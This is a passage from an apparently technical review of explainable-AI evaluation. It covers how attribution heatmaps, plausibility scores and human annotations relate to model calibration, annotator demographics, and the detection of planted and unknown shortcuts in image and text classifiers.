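| Occlusion | 0.710 | 0.247 |
| Input×Gradient, mean | 0.620 | 0.237 |
| Guided Backpropagation, mean | 0.589 | 0.237 |
| Random scores | 0.573 | 0.260 |

Input×Gradient with the norm agreed best with annotators but was barely better than random scores at revealing a model's confidence. Shapley Value Sampling revealed confidence best but ranked fifth of eight on agreement. LIME came second on both, though its advantage over random scores on confidence was small. Across the eight methods, better agreement went with slightly worse estimates of confidence (Spearman correlation of about −0.4), but eight methods are too few to establish a trend.

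A property of Shapley values helps to explain the result. The values for all the words add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for an empty one:

Σ *φᵢ* = *f*(text) − *f*(empty text)

Suppose three words have values of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in one text, and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in another. The totals are 0.60 and 0.06, so the first text gives the model much more evidence. But the word ranking and the average precision are the same for both texts. A display that always gives the strongest word the darkest colour would also make them look alike. Attributions can therefore contain information about confidence that doesn't affect how plausible the highlights look. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) later describes using this confidence test as an additional training signal.

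### Plausibility and calibration in pruned models

In larger models, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, measured plausibility and calibration side by side. They took five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and pruned them, which means removing parts to make a model cheaper to run. They removed up to 16 attention layers, which combine information from different words, and tested the models on eight datasets. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

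ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *n*) × |accuracy*_b* − confidence*_b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the model was right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 97.5%, so its ECE is 0.225.

When models were pruned, changes in their explanations' plausibility did not match changes in their calibration. Calibration worsened in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, often suddenly, while agreement with human highlights fell only modestly. On sentiment tasks, the two Qwen models became better calibrated, but their explanations did not become more plausible. Agreement did not closely follow accuracy either. Removing 16 layers from Mistral 7B reduced its accuracy on easy science questions from 80.9% to 59.2%, with no comparable fall in agreement.

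Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning mostly preserves the ranking of the words, and the overlap scores depend on that ranking. Confidence can change while the ranking stays the same, as in the example of the two texts. But the plausibility measurements are imprecise. Four annotators each marked eight texts per dataset, three of which they shared, so each dataset had only 23 different texts. On seven of the eight datasets, their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29 to 0.41). Tropeano and colleagues also did not calculate a correlation between plausibility and calibration, or check whether individual predictions with low confidence had less plausible highlights.

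Among Delaunay's decision models, those with more plausible explanations tended to be better calibrated on the emergency notes. Nimble-9B had the highest plausibility and the lowest ECE (0.090), while the two smallest models did worst on both. The Spearman correlation between plausibility and low ECE is 0.77 across the six models, but the larger models were generally better at the task, which could explain both their higher plausibility and their better calibration.

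### Confident answers with odd highlights

The confidence that a decision model displays may itself be misleading. Delaunay found that Ollama, the software that ran the models, calculated it from the highest probability alone:

confidence = (*p*ₘₐₓ − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

where *K* is the number of possible answers. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the displayed confidence is 0.844. A slightly older version of the software used a different formula and would have displayed 0.632 for the same prediction. Neither number is the probability that the answer is right, so a comparison between plausibility and "confidence" should use the model's own probabilities.

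High confidence can also make an explanation look worse. One of Delaunay's notes describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke. It also mentions that he wears reading glasses and came by ambulance at a relative's insistence. Tev1-4B correctly classified the case as immediate, with a probability of 0.987. Leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and records the drop in probability, ranked "minutes" first and "droop" second, followed by "glasses", "arrived" and "insistence".

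The stroke signs are redundant, so the model remains almost certain if any one of them is removed. When the model is nearly certain, changes in probability also understate the loss of evidence. A large drop in log-odds, from 4.5 to 2.8, lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Removing any single word from the stroke note changed the probability by less than 0.01, and the leave-one-out ranking partly reflected noise. LIME and two Shapley methods, which remove many combinations of words, ranked words such as "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" near the top. A reader who saw only the leave-one-out highlights might reject a confident and correct answer.

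The relative's insistence was a planted confounder, an alarming detail that has no bearing on the diagnosis. Delaunay added confounders to a third of the notes to check whether models relied on them. For Tev1-0.8B, words from confounders made up 12% to 19% of the highest-ranked words, depending on the attribution method and the form of the question. A random ranking would give about 25%. This suggests that the model did not rely heavily on the confounders when it answered correctly. Delaunay left wrong answers out of this analysis, so it cannot show whether confounders caused the model's errors or whether highlighting them would have warned a user.

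In the same tests, the less faithful method also gave more plausible explanations. On e-SNLI sentence pairs, 58% to 59% of the top words from leave-one-out matched human highlights, compared with 53% to 57% for the Shapley methods and about 22% for a random ranking. But removing the Shapley methods' top words changed the model's predictions more than removing those from leave-one-out, which suggests that the Shapley methods had found more of the words the model used.

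### Whose highlights count

All of these scores use a few people's highlights as the standard. Jakobsen and colleagues tested how much those highlights depend on who makes them. They recruited 744 annotators in six equal groups, one for each combination of two age ranges (35 and under, 38 and over) and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). One person from each group labelled each text and highlighted the words that supported their label. The researchers compared highlights only for texts that all six people had labelled the same way.

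Annotators who agreed on the answer often highlighted different words as the reason. For example, two people might both choose "bus depot" when asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, but one might highlight "people standing" and the other "a line outside". Highlights from young Black annotators tended to differ most from those of other groups, especially in the sentiment tasks.

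In both collections of reviews, the models' highlights also generally agreed more with those of older annotators than with those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity. The exception was White annotators in one collection, where the younger group had the higher median score. On the common-sense questions, agreement showed no large differences between groups.

The size of these differences is hard to interpret. The average token F1 across the 16 models was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Annotators marked about 30% to 33% of the words, and the researchers selected a similar share from each model's attributions, so a random selection would also score about 0.3. If one group marked 35% of the words and another 30%, random highlights would produce a gap of about 0.05. Each text had one annotator per group, so personal habits could also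 contribute to the gap. Testing 16 models against the same annotators does not rule this out.

Researchers usually measure unfairness in a text classifier as a difference in performance between groups. Here, performance is how often the model predicts the label each group chose. Jakobsen and colleagues found no correlation between this performance and how well the model's highlights matched each group's reasons, so a model could predict a group's labels well while matching its reasons poorly. They see this as a hidden bias that could make models less reliable for some groups, but they did not test whether models later made more errors for the poorly matched groups.

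A high average score did not indicate equal treatment of groups either. DistilRoBERTa, a compressed language model, had an average token F1 of 0.36, well above the overall average, but its gap between groups, 0.065, was also larger than average. Larger models did not have smaller gaps.

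## Known biases and overlap scores across image classifiers

A shortcut affects many of a model's predictions in the same way, so it may show up in an average over a dataset even if no single heatmap is conclusive. Bang and colleagues proposed scoring each heatmap against a human annotation, using IoU or the pointing game, and called the mean over all images the model's "explanation alignment". They tested this measure on biases they had planted or exaggerated in the training data, so they knew in advance which models should score badly.

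### Overlap and correctness in Shared Interest

The method grew out of a tool for sorting individual predictions, which Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) described in *Shared Interest*. Besides IoU, the tool calculates how much of the annotation the heatmap covers and how much of the heatmap lies inside the annotation. These scores and the correctness of the prediction define eight patterns. The examples come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

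| Heatmap | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the annotation | Trailer truck, recognised from the whole truck | Moped, classified as "motor scooter" |
| Mostly misses the annotation | Snowmobile, recognised from a helmet | Moped near a church, classified as "church" |
| Covers only part of the annotation | Tractor, recognised from a tyre | Shopping cart holding two whippets, classified as "whippet" |
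| Covers the annotation and its surroundings | Streetcar, recognised with the help of the tracks | Trailer truck beside a field, classified as "harvester" |

A prediction can be right or wrong with any kind of overlap. Boggust and colleagues chose the photographs to illustrate the patterns, so the examples do not show whether errors are more common with one kind of overlap than another. A user who does not know the true label can see the kind of overlap but cannot tell from it whether the prediction is correct.

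Boggust and colleagues also tried the tool with a dermatologist, on a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing heatmaps that matched the lesions, but decided to discard it because many other heatmaps highlighted the surrounding skin or artefacts that occurred only in the benign photographs. Highlighting the surrounding skin could sometimes be reasonable, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion. In a second trial, on beer reviews, a researcher found that incomplete or incorrect annotations caused some of the low scores.

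### A coloured clue beside handwritten digits

For their first test of the average, Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the top left corner of images of handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in one version of the dataset (red for 0, orange for 1, and so on), while the colours were random in the other. They trained a simple convolutional network on each version and made heatmaps from plain gradients.

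| Training data | Accuracy with the clue | Accuracy with random colours | Top pixel on the digit | Top pixel on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Colour gives away the digit | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |

The biased network was slightly more accurate on images with the clue, so someone who tested both networks only on those images would choose it. The overlap scores favor the other network. The square covers about 3% of the image, so the biased network's top pixel would rarely fall inside it by chance.

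The biased network had still learned something about the digits. With random colours, it was right 46.1% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. The pointing game records only the highest-scoring pixel, so it doesn't measure the network's weaker reliance on the rest of the image.

The unbiased network's top pixel missed the digit in 30% of the images, although it never fell on the square. Some of these pixels may be valid evidence. A dark gap on the left side distinguishes a 3 from an 8, for example, but the human annotation contains only the white strokes.

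Bang and colleagues placed the clue outside the digit so that a heatmap could show which of the two the network used. If they had coloured the digit, a network that used only the colour could still have had plausible heatmaps.

### Hair colour and smiles

The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which smiles are more common among black-haired people than among blond ones. Bang and colleagues exaggerated this pattern, so that photographs that fit it outnumbered the others by 100 to 1 in the biased training data and by 10 to 1 in the biased test data. They trained one ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the biased data and another on balanced data, then compared the networks' Grad-CAM heatmaps with a region around the mouth.

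| Training data | Accuracy, biased test set | Accuracy, balanced test set | Average IoU with the mouth | Top pixel on the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 91.8% | 92.4% | 0.175 | 26.3% |
| Biased | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0.005 | 0.0% |

The biased model was right more than 99% of the time on smiling people with black hair and unsmiling people with blond hair. On the two rare combinations, its accuracy was 15% and 47%, or about 31% on average. These made up only one in eleven photographs in the biased test set, so they lowered the overall accuracy only to about (10 × 0.998 + 0.31)/11 = 93.5%, close to the measured 93.6%.

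A developer could have noticed the low mouth score without suspecting hair colour. But as in the earlier wolf example, the score cannot show which predictions are wrong, because the biased model's top pixel was outside the mouth in almost every photograph.

Even the unbiased model's top pixel fell outside the mouth in 73.7% of the photographs. Its heatmaps also covered the cheeks and eyes, which Bang and colleagues consider equally good evidence of a smile.

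### False alarms from a narrow reference

Bang and colleagues then trained three more smile classifiers on the balanced data, all in the same way. This time they compared the heatmaps with outlines of several facial regions. The table shows how often the top pixel fell in each region. The skin region overlaps the others, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Skin |
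|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

Suppose a tester rejects any model whose top pixel is on the mouth in fewer than 10% of photographs. This rule rejects the model biased by hair colour, but also model B, which is about as accurate as the other two and had no hair-colour bias in its training data. A cut-off of 0.1% would separate the two models, but nobody could have chosen it without already knowing which one was biased.

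The gap between A and B may partly reflect Grad-CAM's low resolution, since the nose and mouth are close together. Model B may also have some other bias, since balancing hair colour does not remove every shortcut. Neither possibility would make the mouth score a good test for the bias in question.

Widening the annotation to the skin removes this false alarm, because all three models then score above 99%. But a model that relied on skin tone or make-up would also score highly, and the scores would barely differ between the three models. Their differences could matter to a developer who expects some people's mouths to be covered. Bang and colleagues suggest using the whole face in general, and the mouth alone where it is especially important, as with people who have facial paralysis.

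Model A has the highest IoU with the mouth (0.31) but the lowest with the wider skin annotation (0.13), because a heatmap confined to the mouth covers little of the face. Switching from one annotation to the other would reverse the ranking of models A and B.

Testers can instead score the feature they suspect, as Bang and colleagues did with the coloured square. The three unbiased smile classifiers almost never had their top pixel on the hair, so a high hair score would stand out. The approach in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) needs no human annotation of the right evidence. It ranks the regions of an image by average attribution, then compares that ranking with the rankings from a less biased model and from a model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, such as sex. Both approaches require the tester to know which bias to look for.

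### Planted and natural biases

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, tested whether overlap falls steadily as a bias gets stronger. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, where the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the share of training images in which the background matched the bird, and trained 20 networks at each level. They measured overlap with a form of IoU that needs no threshold.

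The average overlap between heatmap and bird was 0.72 when the background matched the bird in half the training images, and 0.42 when it matched in all of them. Between the same two conditions, worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a model classifies worst, fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Serianni and colleagues describe the two declines as almost exactly proportional, but overlap fell by 42% and worst-group accuracy by 74%, so the drop in overlap understated the loss of accuracy.

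The relationship was much weaker on CelebA. Serianni and colleagues trained classifiers for facial attributes and compared the explanations for 17 of them with outlines of the matching facial region. They found no strong correlation between overlap and worst-group accuracy, where each group was a combination of the attribute and the person's labelled sex.

The heatmaps for "wearing lipstick" had low overlap with the mouth, yet worst-group accuracy was fairly high. They also covered the eyes, eyebrows and nose, much like the heatmaps for "male", so the classifier may have been using signs of a person's sex. If so, it had a bias that showed up in the overlap score but not in worst-group accuracy. Serianni and colleagues left out any group that made up less than 1% of the test images. This probably excluded men wearing lipstick, whom such a classifier would be most likely to misclassify.

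Heatmaps can also suggest a bias that does not exist. The heatmaps for "eyeglasses" and "male" were very similar, with an overlap of 0.86, although the correlation between the two attributes was only 0.26. Serianni and colleagues trained a separate classifier for "male" using only photographs of people with glasses. Its heatmaps highlighted the mouth instead of the eyes, which suggests that the original classifiers had used different features in the same place, a difference that heatmaps cannot show because they mark only location.

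Researchers can measure a known bias more directly by changing the image. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, trained ship classifiers on images in which the hull matched the label 90% of the time, although the label depended on the superstructure, the part above the deck. They then swapped in another ship's hull and counted how often the prediction changed. For one pair of hulls, the swap changed an ordinary classifier's prediction 59% of the time, but only 15% of the time after they retrained its last layer on balanced data.

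Across 45 trained models, the rate of changed predictions had a correlation of −0.94 with worst-group accuracy. This rate varied by 0.27 between methods of removing bias, while heatmap scores from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and RISE, which hides random parts of an image, differed by at most 0.05.

Reliance on an unexpected part does not necessarily cause wrong answers either. Mohammad and Younis studied a classifier of 26 ship types with no planted bias and attributed 46% of its sensitivity to the hull. When they gave a ship the hull of another type, the classifier still predicted the type that matched the superstructure in 73% of cases, and the type that matched the new hull in only 4.8%. They leave open whether the reliance on the hull is a shortcut, since the hull may be legitimate evidence for some ships.

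### Overlap and accuracy across ImageNet classifiers

If overlap indicated that a model had learned its task properly, one would expect more accurate models to have higher averages. Bang and colleagues tested this on their 195 ImageNet classifiers, which had between 1 million and 200 million parameters and differed in accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The human annotations were the boxes that mark the labelled objects. These are some of the models they show:

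| Model | Heatmap method | Accuracy | Average IoU | Top pixel in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt-269 | Plain gradients | 85% | 0.07 | 45% |
| CaiT-S24 | Plain gradients | 85% | 0.05 | 51% |
| ResMLP-12 | Plain gradients | 78% | 0.13 | 78% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | Plain gradients | 63% | 0.13 | 78% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.35 | 68% |
| RegNetX-3.2GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.47 | 88% |
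| RegNetY-1.6GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.57 | 89% |

MobileNetV3-Small was 22 points less accurate than ResNeSt-269 but had higher overlap by both measures. Bang and colleagues think the large boxes raise the overlap scores of its rather unfocused heatmaps. A shortcut can also be a feature of the object itself, for example if a model recognises apples only by their red colour.

The scores depend so strongly on the heatmap method that values from different methods are not comparable. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues warn that this may be due more to the heatmaps than to the models. Transformers process an image as a grid of patches, and their gradient heatmaps often consist of scattered rectangles.

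Bang and colleagues also expected models with high overlap to adapt better to new images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs in 100 classes, by fitting a simple classifier to each model's internal representation with one labelled example per class. Overlap on ImageNet did not correlate with accuracy on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 photographs usually contain a single object, so a model that ignores backgrounds may have had little advantage.

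Boxes are a crude reference because they only mark where an object is. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses a better one, taken from an online game that covered nearly 200,000 ImageNet photographs. Players marked the most informative parts of an object, and a network tried to identify the object from those parts.

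Fel and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between these human maps and gradient heatmaps from 84 models, then divided it by the correlation between groups of players (0.66). DenseNet-121 scored highest, at 38% of the human level, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Agreement with people declined among models more accurate than DenseNet-121. ConvNeXt, the most accurate model (85.8%), reached only 22% of the human level, the same as BagNet-33, which was 63% accurate. Only half of the models matched the human maps better than a fixed map that averages the players' marks over all photographs and mostly highlights the centre.

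*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) extends the comparison to more models. Linsley, Feng and Serre report that agreement peaked with a ResNet-50 trained to resist images deliberately altered to mislead it, then dropped sharply in more accurate models. They argue that the newer models rely on features people do not use, such as background textures. Some of the decline could come from the heatmaps, since many of the most accurate models are transformers. But ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so a transformer architecture cannot explain its low score.

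However, a classifier can be accurate and produce plausible heatmaps. When Fel and colleagues trained four networks to match the human maps as well as the labels, both accuracy and agreement with the maps rose. The decline in agreement among ordinary models probably results from how developers train them. Because of this decline, anyone choosing between today's image classifiers by average overlap could easily pick the less accurate one.

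*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested people directly and also found no link between how understandable a model is and how well it performs. The study used features from six vision transformers. Its 377 participants saw what activated a feature, then clicked where they thought it would respond in a new photograph. The models' scores on this task did not correlate with their performance on any of the benchmarks, though six models are few for such a test. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score in the clicking task.

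### Judging concepts instead of regions

Concept-based explanations could avoid some of the problems with regions, because a concept can describe what a model responds to as well as where. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) represents concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as directions in a model's internal representation. The method erases different combinations of concepts and records whether the prediction changes. An explanation is either a smallest set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction or a smallest set whose removal changes it.

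Canizales and colleagues judged plausibility by asking an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to label each concept as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour they were explaining. An explanation is fully plausible if every concept it treats as present is relevant and every concept it treats as absent is irrelevant. If "boat" and "sea" are relevant to ships and "sausage" is not, an explanation that treats all three as present is only partly plausible.

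The three kinds of classifier tested (CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG-19) all had accuracies above 85%. Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but a substantial share of explanations were only partly plausible. Some of the most widely applicable explanations contained odd concepts. For CLIP, "fairy" and "coal" each helped explain why it correctly recognised farmland in satellite images, and "sausage" appeared alongside "boat", "wreck" and "sea" in an explanation for ships.

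CLIP had the most plausible explanations and VGG-19 the least plausible, but this difference may not reflect how the models classify images. The concepts come from CLIP's own representation, so Canizales and colleagues had to translate between two representations for the other models. They acknowledge that a poor translation could explain VGG-19's low score.

The human reference problem also takes another form, because Canizales and colleagues treat water in pictures of ships as a spurious cue, while a person might consider it reasonable supporting evidence. A language model can label hundreds of concepts cheaply, but its labels determine which classifiers look biased. The study includes both correct and incorrect predictions but does not test whether explanations of the incorrect ones are less plausible.

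## Shortcuts the tester does not know about

In the digit and smile experiments, the researchers knew which bias to look for, so they could check whether heatmaps fell on the coloured square or the hair. A tester who receives a finished model often doesn't know this. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer who has to assess a network that detects knee arthritis. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag printed on the X-rays.

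A tester who does not suspect a particular shortcut has to browse heatmaps and notice something odd. In a random sample of 20 images, the chance that at least one contains the shortcut feature is 99% if the feature appears in 20% of all images, but only 18% if it appears in 1%.

### Shortcuts inside the expected region

Some shortcuts lie inside the object, like the red colour of the apples in the earlier example, so a faithful heatmap still marks the right region. A classifier could also recognise cats only by the texture of their fur. If all the training photographs of one class are slightly out of focus, a network can identify that class by the blur along the object's edges.

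In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a dataset of small clothing pictures on photographic backgrounds and gave the networks one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. Masking everything outside the garment removes the patch and the background but leaves the colour cast on the garment. A network could therefore rely on the colour and still have a heatmap that lies entirely on the garment.

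The researchers measured the networks' reliance on shortcuts without using heatmaps. They tested each network on images that contained only the garment and on images that contained only the shortcut, then calculated

Φ = accuracy on garment-only images − accuracy on shortcut-only images

A network with 40% accuracy on the first set and 90% on the second has a Φ of −50 percentage points, so it depends mostly on the shortcut.

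Dembinsky and colleagues also trained networks so that their heatmaps would fall on the garment. This raised the share of the heatmap's weight inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background masked out raised average accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, although it helped less with the colour cast. A large improvement in plausibility was therefore an unreliable sign that a network had stopped using its shortcut.

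### A tag, a stripe and a blur

For their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

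To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and calculated

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the marked class

They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores were below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

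| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network on an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks on an image without the signal | Low |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal networks on an image with the signal | Low |
| False alarm, ideal map | Normal network on an image with the signal, and the ideal map | Low |

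The cause-for-concern measure represents a tester who does not know the signal and sees only images without it. If the two networks' heatmaps look alike on such images, nothing warns the tester that one network is defective. These are the results for four attribution methods on the hand X-rays:

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
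| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and the results for the stripe were similar. None reliably revealed the blur, even on images that contained it. The blur affected only the background, so a faithful heatmap could have highlighted that region.

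The methods also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients from the normal network matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those from the network that used the tag (0.71). This may be because a tag has sharp edges, which saliency maps tend to pick up anyway. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless the tester also checks whether the tag affects the prediction.

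The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but for three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale. The two networks' heatmaps did differ, but those of two normal networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, and the measure does not include that comparison. A tester also usually has no normal version of the network to compare with.

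### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not use heatmaps. One of them, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect, plus the planted signals. TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they looked only at the six anatomical concepts, the scores did not differ significantly between normal and spurious networks. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

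The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If the test image had a tag and the network relied on tags, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. A tester could notice this, but only after choosing a test image with a tag. In the spurious networks, more of the top-ranked images also came from the same class as the test image. This normally looks reassuring, so it could increase a tester's confidence in a defective network.

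Software can propose concepts so that the tester doesn't have to think of them. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and groups similar segments. The researchers tried several ways of cutting up the images, but the tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of cases, and the approach did not work for the stripe or the blur.

### What people noticed

An earlier experiment had shown that people can see a shortcut in a heatmap and still hesitate to reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was right 97% of the time on pictures of the backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

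Most of the 15 attribution methods tested highlighted the background. Thirteen had similarities of 0.44 to 0.70 with a mask of the background, while the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second reference, but the researchers built that reference partly from each method's own heatmap of the empty background, which made a high score easier to reach.

Fifty-four people then played the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. Across the three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most participants said the second model's heatmaps had not highlighted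 what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

Participants rejected models with other defects more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. These models had learned from mislabelled images, had lost the weights of their top layer, or had to classify breeds that were not in their training data. Checking the predictions can reveal these defects, but a model with a shortcut gives correct answers as long as the shortcut is present in the test images. The researchers note that people might rely less on the predictions in a task where they lack the expertise to easily tell whether an answer is right.

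The 2022 user study, with 200 participants, directly tested whether it helps to know about a possible shortcut. The researchers told one group about potential shortcuts and did not tell the other. The table gives the median ratings on the same kind of five-point scale.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
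| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants with TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below the middle of the scale. TCAV lists the tag or stripe by name, so these participants could look up the score for the feature they had heard about. Informed participants with heatmaps still gave a median of 3.

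The explanations had some effect on uninformed participants, whose median rating of the spurious model was 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. With heatmaps or TCAV, they also rated the normal model higher than the spurious one. But a rating of 3 would not necessarily stop a company from using the model. About half the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

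Explanations can also make an unfair model look fair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), participants saw different amounts of accurate but irrelevant explanatory information about a discriminatory model. Those who saw the most trusted the model more than those who saw the least (25.3 versus 16.8 on the trust scale).

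### Information that people cannot see

A heatmap may contain signs of a shortcut that people miss. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to the 2022 experiments by replacing the human observer with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used heatmaps from 70 networks in each group to train the classifier to distinguish the groups, then tested it on the remaining 30 in each. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

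On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right for 98.7% to 100% of heatmaps, depending on the signal. It did almost as well on images that lacked the signal and weren't in the class the signal marked, where the researchers saw no obvious clue. On a collection of flat shapes, its overall accuracy was lower, at 72% to 83%. One signal was faint noise over the whole image, so heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that has no particular location.

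However, the classifier was trained on 70 examples of networks with the same shortcut it had to detect. A tester who doesn't know the shortcut cannot train such a classifier. The experiment shows that the heatmaps contain information about the shortcut, but not how to extract it without knowing what to look for.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures. In a simple test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while a perfect heatmap scored 1.000. In the 2022 experiments, however, the similarity between random images was close to 0. What an SSIM value means therefore depends heavily on the images and how researchers process them.

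### Planted marks on chest X-rays

The choice of explanation method also matters. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained networks to detect an enlarged heart and added one of three marks to some of the positive X-rays: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a dark slanted edge across the lower part of the image. The test images had the same marks in the same proportions. The networks' AUROC rose with the share of positive X-rays that were marked, and almost reached 1 when all of them were. As in the digit experiment, someone judging by performance alone would have preferred the biased networks.

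To score the explanations, the researchers took images for which adding the mark changed the prediction, and calculated

confounder sensitivity = (pixels of the mark among the top 10% of the heatmap) / (all pixels of the mark)

If a tag has 200 pixels and 150 of them are in the heatmap's top 10%, the score is 0.75. A random heatmap would score about 0.10. The tag's size can limit the score. If the tag covers 20% of the image, at most half of its pixels can be in the top 10%, so the score can't exceed 0.5.

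Two of the six methods did well. SHAP, which scores patches of neighbouring pixels together, was very good at finding the small tag but poor at finding the lines. Attri-Net had the most even results. It is a classifier that draws a map for each disease and then bases its prediction on the maps, so a tester cannot apply it to a finished network of another design. In a later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), the model's map for an enlarged heart had a confounder sensitivity of 0.747 for a planted tag. Training the model to avoid the tag reduced this to 0.002.

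Guided Backpropagation had similar scores whether or not the network relied on the mark. This fits the hand X-ray results, where it was best at highlighting a known tag but also most prone to false alarms.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably find false reasoning. But they calculated the scores knowing where each mark was, and did not ask people to look for the marks. High confounder sensitivity means the heatmap contains evidence of a shortcut, but a radiologist who doesn't expect one might still overlook that evidence or take it for an ordinary feature of the image.

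### Real shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

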